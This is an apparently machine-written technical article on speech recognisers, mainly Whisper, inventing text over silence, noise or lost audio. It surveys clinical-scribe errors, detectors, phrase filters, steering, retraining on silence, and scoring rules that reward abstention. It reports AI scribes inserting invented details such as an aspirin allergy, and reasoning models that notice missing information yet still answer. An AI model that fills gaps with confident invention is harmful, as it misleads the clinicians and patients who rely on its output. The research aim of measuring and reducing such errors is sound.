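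In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, appeared in the note instead. Two of the products also described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls.

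The test conditions made some of these errors more likely, because the scribes had no patient records to take names and dates from. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Speech recognition can't explain all of the remaining errors, since one product received written transcripts instead of audio and still had errors in 21.3% of its notes.

The headline figure also depends heavily on the standard the reviewers were told to apply. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, but also judged that all nine sampled errors the AI panel had rejected were genuine, so the strict count is probably too low.

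It is fairer to compare AI-drafted notes with doctors' own notes than with a perfect record. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. But unlike with many ordinary slips, a scribe that invents an aspirin allergy could have marked the information as missing. Fox and colleagues found that the products filled such gaps with specific details, although they didn't count how often a product marked one as unknown.

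### A transcript line with its gaps marked

Suppose a patient says that he takes one tablet every morning, and a cough covers "tablet". He pauses for four seconds, then says that he is allergic to something, but a burst of static covers the word. An ordinary transcript might read:

> I take one tablet every morning. Thank you. I'm allergic to aspirin, so I never take that.

A marked version would read:

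> I take one {tablet?} every morning. {no speech} I'm allergic to {word lost}, so I never take that.

The software could store the line as a series of timed stretches, each with a status:

| Seconds | Status | Text | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.8 | Heard | I take one | Clear audio |
| 0.8–1.2 | Guessed | tablet | Cough; 80% "tablet", 15% "capsule" |
| 1.2–2.0 | Heard | every morning | Clear audio |
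| 2.0–6.0 | Empty | | No speech |
| 6.0–7.0 | Heard | I'm allergic to | Clear audio |
| 7.0–8.0 | Lost | | Speech under static; no good guess |
| 8.0–9.5 | Heard | so I never take that | Clear audio |

"Lost" needs its own status because a blank could otherwise mean either a pause or lost speech. The doctor can ignore the pause but should ask about the allergy again, which takes a few seconds while the patient is still in the room. The same stored record can be used by a speech therapist, who might want to see the four-second pause, and by a speaker with aphasia, who might prefer to hide it.

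Researchers could use the marks to calculate Manski's bounds. Suppose that in 1,000 such transcripts, 50 patients clearly report an aspirin allergy, 30 answers are lost and the other 920 patients clearly report no aspirin allergy. The true share is between 5% and 8%. If the software had written "aspirin" in all 30 gaps, the researchers would have found 8% and had no reason to doubt it.

The marks depend on the accuracy of the detectors that supply them, and false alarms could easily outnumber real inventions. Suppose a 2,000-word consultation transcript contains five invented words, and a detector flags 90% of invented words and 2% of genuine ones. It would flag about 4.5 invented words and 40 genuine ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right. A busy doctor would probably soon stop checking them. A service could show only the flags on drugs, doses and allergies, but then an invented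 symptom would go unmarked, and readers might trust it more because other words had flags.

Timed marks are also much more useful if the audio still exists. A service could keep the whole recording until the doctor signs the note and then delete it, which would limit the privacy risk but prevent a later audit. It could instead keep only the guessed and lost stretches, here 1.4 seconds out of 9.5. Someone could then check the tablet and listen again for the allergy, but if the software had labelled an invented "aspirin" as heard, the audio needed to catch the error would be gone.

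## Detecting gaps before and after transcription

Before software can mark a stretch of audio as heard, lost or empty, it has to detect whether the stretch contains any speech. It can do this before transcription with a voice activity detector, during transcription by using the recogniser's internal values, or afterwards by checking the finished text.

### How a voice activity detector works

Silero, a popular detector, is a small neural network. It cuts audio into 32-millisecond frames and gives each one a probability of containing speech, according to *speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for the phonetics program Praat.

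These probabilities fluctuate, so the software needs a rule for turning them into stretches of speech. In ricky0123's *Algorithm*, a guide for programmers, a stretch begins when a frame's probability exceeds an upper threshold and ends once the probabilities have stayed below a lower threshold for a set time.

The settings matter a lot for hesitant speakers. Suppose someone says "I want" clearly, pauses for 1.2 seconds to find a word and then says "tea" quietly. The frames might score about 0.9 for "I want", 0.1 for the pause and 0.4 for "tea".

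| Upper threshold | Lower threshold | Waiting time | Words that reach the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 seconds | I want |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2 seconds | I want tea |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 seconds | I want tea |

With the first settings, "tea" is lost and nothing in the transcript shows it. A longer wait keeps the word because the stretch is still open when it comes, but it also sends the whole pause to the recogniser. Judging by Barański and colleagues' tests with added sounds, that is fairly harmless for a pause of about a second, but a speaker searching for a word can pause for much longer. Lower thresholds also keep "tea", but fan noise that scores 0.35 would then count as speech.

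### Quiet, slurred and halting speech

Google's Project Euphonia has collected over a million recordings from about 2,000 people with speech disorders. In *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024), the team ran an off-the-shelf speech detector on 825,000 of them. The detector found no speech in about 8,000. Speech therapists listened to 596 of those and heard somebody speaking in 47.7%.

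If the 596 are typical, the detector missed under 0.5% of spoken recordings (about 3,800 of some 820,000), not half of all disordered speech. Almost every recording contains speech, so even a good detector's few "no speech" results will include many mistakes.

However, the detector disproportionately missed speech from certain people, including those who had lost their larynx or had vocal cord paralysis. Jiang and colleagues picked 20 speakers from the worst-affected groups, with 32,000 recordings between them. The detector would have rejected about 4,000 of these recordings, or one in eight, while a different detector would have rejected about 500. The team decided not to use any detectors to prepare its data.

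Training a speech detector on one person's voice can help when standard detectors fail. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser built for a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. Standard detectors couldn't reliably distinguish the teenager's weak voice from other sounds, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on about 18 minutes of labelled audio, half of it speech. They set a low threshold of 0.3 and allowed pauses of up to two seconds.

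The character error rate (the word error rate computed on letters) averaged 65.2% without this detector, 50.6% with it, and 44.4% when people marked the speech by hand. The detector thus removed about 70% of the difference between using no detector and marking by hand. In free conversation, most of the remaining difference came from false alarms when the other person spoke.

Halting speech makes it harder to place the boundaries of words and pauses. Mirheidari, Ing and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic estimation of verbal fluency index in people with Motor Neuron Disease*, recorded 42 people who had a minute to name words beginning with P or S. The recordings are mostly single words separated by gaps. The recogniser's word times were too imprecise to measure these gaps, so the researchers corrected them with a detector's output. Even then, their combined measure of mislabelled time was 6.9%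 for P words and 11.8% for S words with the Silero detector, and up to 20.7% with two others. Timed marks in a transcript would contain such errors too.

These speakers had conditions other than aphasia, and aphasia doesn't in itself weaken the voice. But if detectors also miss some words from people with aphasia, the non-vocal shares in the two aphasia studies are too high for that group.

A detector does less harm when it is used only to choose where to cut a recording. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) describes software that cut recordings into pieces of about 15 seconds, in the middle of silences, and kept all the audio. The recogniser can still receive a quiet word that the detector misses, but it can also receive the pauses, so this method doesn't stop it from inventing text over them.

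### Checking the finished text

Since recognisers repeat the same inventions, software can search a transcript for them. Zolkepli has collected 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages.

A list of invented phrases has to leave out those that people often say. Barański and colleagues kept a phrase only if Whisper had invented it more than four times and its log-probability in their Wikipedia model was below −10. "Thanks for watching" qualifies, but "thank you" doesn't.

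These rules keep most of Whisper's inventions off the list. "Thank you" and ten other common outputs that fail the probability test make up 39% of the inventions in the collection, and outputs that appeared only once make up another 33%. The list can therefore match at most about 28% of the inventions as whole phrases. It matches somewhat more in practice because the software also finds listed phrases inside longer text.

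The list still deletes some real speech. If a lecturer ends a recording with "thank you for watching", the phrase disappears from the transcript because the search uses only the text. Barański and colleagues suggest adapting the list to its use, for example by always deleting subtitle credits from a doctor's dictation.

Barański and colleagues also propose checking each match against the audio. Forced alignment finds the best place in the recording for each speech sound in a given text. It returns an answer even when nobody spoke, but the sounds then tend to have low probabilities or odd durations. A real "thank you for watching" should align well, so the software can keep it. This check needs the audio and more computing time, and they do not report separately how many genuine phrases it saves.

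Removing loops has a similar drawback, because people do repeat themselves. Zolkepli tested recognisers on 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. In 95% of the clips, Whisper large-v3 wrote no more repeats than the clip contained. For large-v3-turbo, the worst 5% had at least 18 times too many. Cutting every loop to a single copy would remove those extra words but also erase real repetitions that a speech therapist may want to count.

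Another check compares the transcript with a speech detector's output. To find invented text in real audio, Zolkepli searched for clips in which a recogniser wrote words although the detector Silero found no speech, or wrote a run of at least six repeated tokens. The search kept 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, compared with 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which has similar sources but is already cut down to speech.

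The Euphonia results show the risk of relying on such a mismatch. When a speaker has a weak voice, the recogniser may be right and the detector wrong, so flagging the words for checking is safer than deleting them.

### The remedies compared

Barański and colleagues compared several remedies on speech with added non-speech sounds, none of which had been used to build the phrase list. The table gives results for sounds that didn't overlap the speech. The silence setting is an option in Whisper's software that skips long silences, here those over 20 seconds.

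| Remedy | Detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's silence setting | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC, an older voice activity detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Phrase list and loop removal | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, phrase list and loop removal | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Without any remedy, Whisper made more errors than there were spoken words, so its word error rate exceeded 100%. Silero removed most of these errors, and adding the text checks removed a few more. When the noise also ran under the speech, Silero and the text checks together had a word error rate of 9.4%. Cleaning the audio with noise-reduction software didn't reduce the invented text.

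The middle column counts only loops and listed phrases, which the remedy deletes, so the count has to be zero however well the phrase list works. The word error rate is a better measure. It is 17.1%, twice the rate with Silero, which suggests that a good deal of unlisted invented text remained. The detected count is a poor measure of the other remedies too, since WebRTC left fewer detected inventions than the silence setting but had a much higher error rate.

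The test also favours detectors, because its speech was clear and louder than the added sounds. There were few quiet or slurred words for Silero to delete, so the 8.0% may not hold for speakers with dysarthria or aphasia.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a larger gap between the two approaches. They built a phrase list from 1,200 environmental sounds and tested it on three other sets of clips. On average, the list cut the share of clips with invented text from 47.2% to only 44.1%, while the silence detector built into WhisperX, a version of Whisper, cut it to 5.2%. Their list was probably much shorter than Barański and colleagues', but the result shows that a list can transfer poorly to new sounds.

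### Steering the encoder

The remaining approach works on the recogniser's internal values. The June 2026 study *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* took these values from Whisper's encoder. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. If $h$ is the encoder's list of values at one moment, the features $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ are

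$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$, while the function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. For large-v3, the autoencoder turned 1,280 values into 10,240 features, with 50 active at a time. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable property of the sound.

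The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's built-in silence rule. They scored it by the chance that it ranked a clip that got past the rule above one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the full test set, the classifier was better than guessing but far from perfect, averaging 0.80 across all encoder layers for large-v3 and 0.74 for the small model. Later layers did better than early ones. The unprocessed encoder values gave similar scores, 0.77 for large-v3 and 0.76 for the small model.

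The same features allow steering, which means changing a model's internal values while it runs. The researchers chose the features that mattered most to the classifier and shifted them:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,s\odot\bar z$$

Here $\bar z$ holds each feature's average level, $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The entries of $s$ are −1 for chosen features linked to getting past the rule, +1 for chosen features linked to the opposite, and 0 for all the rest. For large-v3, changing ten features was enough. The results show a large benefit and an uneven cost:

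| Model | Non-speech clips that pass as speech | Word error rate, clear English | Character error rate, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.6% | 3.50% | 27.0% |
| Small, steered | 14.1% | 4.45% | 93.0% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.9% | 2.11% | 10.5% |
| Large-v3, steered at the last layer | 29.0% | 2.38% | 39.3% |
| Large-v3, steered at two layers | 27.3% | 3.70% | 66.2% |

The first column, like the study's other rates, is based on Whisper's scores. Steering only the last layer does little harm to English transcription but makes Mandarin transcription nearly unusable. The researchers suggest this is partly because the autoencoders' training data included no Chinese speech. Even passing the values through the autoencoder without steering raised the Mandarin error rate. An earlier study, *AudioSAE* (2026), reported only the smaller increase in English errors. Steering cut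 false detections of speech from 37% to 11% but raised the word error rate from 5.1% to 5.5%.

### Removing directions from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead, in a method published in September 2026. They took non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text and others for which it correctly wrote nothing, paired them up and subtracted one set of decoder values from the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, then gave the directions in which the two sets differed most. These directions make up what the paper calls the hallucination space. While Whisper runs, the software removes the part of the decoder's values that lies along them:

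$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

Each row of $B$ is a direction of length 1. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the values (5, 0) have a component of 3 along that direction. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in that direction. For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions at layer 28 of the decoder's 32 layers.

The change raises Whisper's no-speech probability for clips without speech, and the software discards any text for which this probability exceeds 0.6. The researchers tested the change on every clip, and also tested a gated version that applies it only when Whisper's original no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table compares both versions with the detector in WhisperX. The first column averages results from three sets of non-speech clips, and the other two show results for clear audiobook speech.

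| Method, with large-v3 | Clips with invented text | Word error rate | Speech clips wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| WhisperX's detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

For this kind of speech, the separate detector looks like the better choice. Gated projection leaves slightly less invented text, but it discards nearly 3% of clips of someone reading clearly. The result might differ for voices that detectors miss, although projection could reject those voices more often too. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or a human check, which would limit the damage in either case.

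### Is the fault in the encoder or the decoder?

If the encoder's output already shows that nobody is speaking, Whisper's invented text must be partly due to how the decoder uses that output. The June study doesn't establish that the output shows this, because its classifier compared non-speech clips only with one another, not with speech. The encoder may represent some noises as speech, in which case the decoder is correctly transcribing a misleading input.

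*Beyond Transcription* offers a more direct test, using a linear rule to distinguish speech from non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as words. The rule perfectly separated 400 clips of each kind using values from any decoder layer from 10 to 28. The decoder receives the sound only through the encoder, so the encoder's output seems to contain the information needed to tell them apart.

The researchers weakened their test by taking the values at the last token, after Whisper had written its text. By then the values also reflect the words, and "thanks for watching" is easy to distinguish from a line of an audiobook. A stricter test would use the values from before the first word, or recordings of people actually saying the stock phrases. Zolkepli's 29,112 synthetic clips of such phrases would suit the purpose.

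The projection results avoid this weakness, because the decoder computes the no-speech probability before it produces any text. Removing the same four directions from every clip cut the share of city sounds with invented text from 76.08% to 0.87%, while about 90% of clear speech clips still got through. The same change can affect the two groups so differently only if the decoder's values already differ between them, and at that stage the difference must come from the audio. This is good evidence that Whisper's decoder often has the information it needs to output no text but doesn't use it.

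The encoder still matters. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* tested two NVIDIA recognisers, a CTC model and a transducer, by bypassing one encoder block at a time. The researchers measured the share of transcripts that had, roughly, no run of four words in common with the correct text. Bypassing the last block raised this share by 94 to 99 percentage points in the CTC model and by 42 to 88 points in the transducer, depending on the type of recording. Bypassing a middle block raised it by at most 8.5 points.

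But the damaged recognisers produced garbled text or loops. An AI judge found no fluent invention in 354 transcripts from these and related tests. Whisper did invent fluent text when *Beyond Transcription* skipped its last few encoder layers and gave the decoder the unfinished output. For example, it transcribed a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The comparison is loose because the two experiments damaged the encoders in different ways, but it suggests that poor encoder output leads to fluent invention mainly when the decoder can write well on its own.

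Loops also point to the connection between the encoder and decoder. Whisper's decoder takes in the encoder's output through cross-attention. On 102 recordings prone to loops, *Beyond Transcription* replaced cross-attention values with those from a recording that didn't cause loops. Doing this in one layer fixed 76% of the cases, and a second layer fixed another 13%. The same replacement in the parts of the decoder that process only its own values had no measurable effect.

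## Training models to leave a gap empty

Whisper's decoder often has the information it needs to output no text, so developers have tried to train it to do so. A model should leave a blank if nobody spoke, but if a cough or a dropped line hid the words, it should report that they can't be determined from the recording. Both count as abstention. Developers can teach the first by pairing silent recordings with empty transcripts, but for the second a model has to weigh its chance of being right against how serious a mistake would be.

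### Training on silence alone

The obvious remedy is to add recordings without speech to the training data, each with an empty transcript. NVIDIA did this for Canary-1B-v2, as did the developer Mesolitica for its Malay versions of Whisper. Zolkepli measured how often Mesolitica's models produced text from audio without speech. Zolkepli also measured how often they correctly transcribed phrases that speech recognisers often invent, such as "thank you for watching", when someone actually said them.

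| Model | Words on room tone (42 clips) | Words on music (600 clips) | Words on other sounds (1,168 clips) | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Mesolitica, tuned from turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |
| Mesolitica, tuned from large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |

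The Mesolitica model tuned from turbo wrote far less text over non-speech audio than turbo did, but it also returned nothing for 58.0% of the clips that contain a repeated word or phrase. Zolkepli concludes that it learned to write less text in general rather than to detect silence.

This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. Mesolitica specialised its models in Malay, but the test phrases come from 83 languages, so specialisation could account for much of the loss. In a typical language, the model's character error rate was 126%, against 7.8% for turbo. The other Mesolitica model recovered even fewer phrases, although it wrote more text over silence.

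Zolkepli's own training runs are better evidence. Zolkepli trained large-v3 further in 33 runs on a mix of 36,183 clips, 77% of which had empty transcripts. Thirty of the models kept their word error rate on English audiobooks at or below 4%. These 30 recovered only 53.5% to 60.2% of the spoken phrases, and they still produced words for 80% to 98% of a set of real recordings without speech. The models from two other runs produced words for only 15.0% and 7.1% of those recordings, but they recovered only 51.1% and 29.2% of the phrases, respectively.

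Training on too many silent clips can bias a model towards blanks, just as training on too few can bias it towards text. Suppose developers include silent clips five times as often as they occur in practice ($s=5$ in the earlier formula). This does little harm to clear speech. If only 0.1% of recordings with a certain sound contain no speech, the probability of a blank rises only to 0.5%. But if recordings with a faint sound contain no speech 30% of the time, the probability rises to 68%, and the model would leave them blank even though 70% of them contain words. This would most affect people with weak voices.

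### Tuning three attention heads

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) also trained on silence alone, but changed only a small part of the decoder. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19, which determine how much each token already in the transcript influences the next one. The researchers switched off the heads with the same number in every layer, one number at a time, and each time ran the model on 8,732 city sounds.

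With every head on, large-v3 produced some output for 99.97% of the clips. It wrote "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. Switching off head 1 lowered the rate by more than 30 percentage points, and heads 6 and 11 had the next largest effects. Wang and colleagues also report that switching off any of 12 other heads raised the rate, which they take as a sign that those heads resist noise. But the rate could rise by only about three clips from 99.97%, so these increases are almost no evidence for that.

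They then trained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

| Change to large-v3 | City sounds with any output | Word error rate, clear audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1 and 11 off | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
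| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 off | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 trained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Training the three heads on silent clips worked much better than switching them off, and it also cut outputs longer than five tokens from 742 to 91. Training the whole decoder on the same clips made the model useless for speech.

Wang and colleagues say that three of the 20 heads cause over 75% of the inventions. The table doesn't support such a clear division, because the heads' effects aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more output than switching off head 1 alone. The numbering is also arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no inherent connection with head 1 in the next. With 32 layers, the "three heads" are 96 separate units out of 640.

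The result may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the same city sounds to choose the heads, decide how long to train and report the outcome. They checked accuracy only on English audiobooks. In Zolkepli's runs, models often kept their accuracy on English audiobooks while losing spoken phrases and doing worse in other languages, so Calm-Whisper may have drawbacks that would not show up in this test.

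### Recordings in which somebody says the phrase

Zolkepli's remedy is to add recordings in which a voice really says "thank you for watching", with those words as the transcript. The same text is then correct for one recording and wrong for another, so the model must use the sound to get both right.

Zolkepli kept only the invented phrases on the list that had turned up at least twice, which left 3,882 phrases in 85 languages, typically two words long. Zolkepli then used synthetic voices to read them aloud and discarded any clip from which a recogniser couldn't recover the phrase. This left 22,845 clips for training and 6,267 for testing.

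Each of the 33 training set-ups then ran twice, once with the spoken phrases and once without. The set-ups differed in how much of the model could change and how fast it learned.

| Measure | Pairs in which the phrases helped | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings without speech on which the model wrote words | 31 of 33 | −11.8 points |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 32 of 33 | +18.6 points |
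| Mean character error rate over 58 languages | 31 of 33 | −10.7 points |

Every run used 16,000 clips. About 12,300 had empty transcripts in the runs without the phrases, compared with about 7,500 in the runs with them. The models therefore usually produced less text during silence when they were trained on fewer silent clips. This is good evidence that the contrast between speech and silence matters more than the amount of silence.

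It is less clear whether the speech has to consist of invented phrases. These phrases added thousands of speech clips in dozens of languages, and perhaps any such speech would have helped. A third set of runs with ordinary sentences in the same languages could test this.

Zolkepli's best model improved on large-v3 in three respects and was worse in two:

| Measure | Large-v3 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
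| Words on room tone | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words on real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Mean character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The room-tone result is the least reliable. The 2.4% rate comes from one clip out of 42, so the true rate could easily be as high as 12%. The clips are also quite alike, because Zolkepli made them from six levels of noise at seven lengths.

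The 4,421 real recordings are a much better test, and the best model still wrote words on nearly half of them. Zolkepli had collected such recordings because large-v3 wrote words over them, so its rate of 99.9% is expected. Large-v2 and turbo wrote words on all of them, so the problem isn't limited to large-v3.

The gain in recovered phrases may be partly due to the voices, since the same synthesisers produced the training and test clips. Every tuned model did worse than large-v3 on the 58-language test, but the mean doesn't show how much accuracy fell in a typical language, because a few languages that Whisper can hardly transcribe dominate it. Large-v3's own character error rate for Amharic, for example, is 181%.

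Zolkepli says nobody would ship a model with a word error rate above 4% on the English audiobooks, and the best model narrowly misses that standard. Adding the phrases to its training also made it write words on more of the real recordings without speech, 47.8% against 15.0%, as happened in one other training pair. It still ranks as the best because the model trained without them recovered barely half the spoken phrases. A run that met the 4% limit recovered 81.0% of the phrases and wrote words on 61.1% of the real recordings.

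The choice of which parts to train also mattered. The model still wrote words on 76% to 91% of the real recordings when training with the phrases changed only its attention parts. Also training the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, lowered the rate in all 15 matched comparisons. This seems to conflict with *Calm-Whisper*, which trained only attention heads. But *Calm-Whisper* used different training data and tested its model on city sounds, which are easier than the recordings Zolkepli chose because large-v3 failed on them. Running the *Calm-Whisper* model on Zolkepli's benchmark would allow a fair comparison.

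### Do later models inherit the fault?

Developers who train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts usually try to remove invented text first. NVIDIA's pipeline for Granary filters it out, and Distil-Whisper's developers kept only the transcripts that passed an accuracy check. Zolkepli argues that this cleans the data but does not stop the new model from inventing text. When Whisper transcribes music as "thank you for watching", the filter deletes the recording along with the text, so the new model never trains on that music with an empty transcript. Most speech collections contain few silent clips anyway.

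A developer could instead keep the recording and replace the invented text with an empty transcript. Zolkepli did this with 3,656 real clips.

The argument is most convincing for a new model that starts from Whisper's weights and so inherits its behaviour. A model trained from scratch would be untrained on silence, and its output on silence would depend on how it generalises. Zolkepli didn't test any of the distilled models. Large-v3 offers a rough check, because 80% of its training audio had transcripts from large-v2. It produced words on 97.0% of the music clips, compared with 98.7% for large-v2, as we would expect if it had inherited the fault. However, both versions were also trained on internet captions, which could have caused the same behaviour independently.

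However, training on filtered transcripts evidently doesn't have to make a model invent more text. According to Wang and colleagues, Distil-Whisper's developers found that their model invented less text than Whisper on long recordings.

### Why tests reward guessing

Training on silent recordings can't teach a model what to do when a value exists but the input doesn't reveal it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

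Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing when unsure because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are in effect training them to guess.

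Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering pays on average if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. The paper gives it as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so it should say "I don't know".

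Stating the threshold $t$ matters because the same model should guess freely when $t$ is 0 but answer only if nearly certain when $t$ is 0.9.

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the rule for $t=0.5$. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score. The published figures allow us to work out roughly how many answers were wrong, and what other penalties would do to the scores:

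| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the models would answer the same questions under a higher penalty. A model that adapted to the stated threshold would decline more often and lose less.

### A score for transcripts

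Whisper's training didn't involve exam points, but developers compare recognisers by word error rate, which has a similar flaw. If a cough hides a word that was certainly spoken, leaving it out counts as one error (a deletion) and a wrong guess also counts as one (a substitution), so guessing the word can't score worse than leaving a blank.

If nobody may have spoken, the calculation changes. Let $h$ be the chance that a gap hides one word, and $q$ the chance that the best guess is right if it does. A blank costs $h$ errors on average, and a guess costs $1-hq$, so guessing pays when

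$$h>\frac{1}{1+q}$$

If context makes the word 95% certain, guessing lowers the expected word error rate once $h$, the probability that a word was spoken, exceeds 51%. If the guess has only a 1% chance of being right, $h$ has to exceed 99%. Word error rate therefore discourages guesses over an unexplained silence, but favours even a very unlikely guess when a word was certainly spoken. It also gives no credit for marking a word as lost.

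A score that matches Kalai and colleagues' rule would treat each gap as a question with three possible replies: words, a blank, or a note that speech may be lost. Correct words or a correct blank would earn 1 point, a wrong reply of either kind would cost $t/(1-t)$, and the note would earn 0. A blank has to count as an answer here, because it tells the reader that nobody spoke. With $t=0.75$ and the made-up probabilities from the earlier examples:

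| Gap | Likeliest reply | Chance that it is right | Expected score | What the recogniser should output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room tone | Blank | 99.8% | 0.99 | Blank |
| Cough in mid-sentence | The guessed word | 93% | 0.72 | The word |
| Two silent seconds, cause unknown | Blank | 50% | −1.00 | A note |
| Two silent seconds, log shows lost data | Blank | 10% | −2.60 | A note |

The threshold could depend on the content. For a drug name in a medical note, $t$ might be 0.9, so a wrong word would lose 9 points.

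A recogniser could earn many points on such a score from easy silences, so evaluators should report scores for gaps with and without speech separately. They also need to know what each gap hid, so they could make the gaps themselves by covering words in a clean recording with noise.

### Questions with missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Its introductory example asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted all the information before the final question.

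Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Letting models reason for longer generally led to more correct answers on solvable problems but less abstention on unsolvable ones. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

A model's reasoning often mentions the missing information. *AbstentionBench* describes models that express doubt while reasoning and then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured detection and abstention separately, using a language model to check whether the reasoning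 identified the gap and whether the final answer declined the question.

Before training, the models that Gu and colleagues tested declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The researchers then trained two of them by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The share of questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. But its reasoning identified the gap in 77.8% of questions, so in at least 14% the model identified the gap and still answered.

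The proposed remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict is "unanswerable". Crews in the wetland survey followed a similar two-step process, first recording whether there was any water to measure. With this training, the models abstained in nearly every case where they had identified a gap.

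The points they used for training differ from Kalai and colleagues' rule in an important way:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough information | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks information | Not possible | 0 | 1 |

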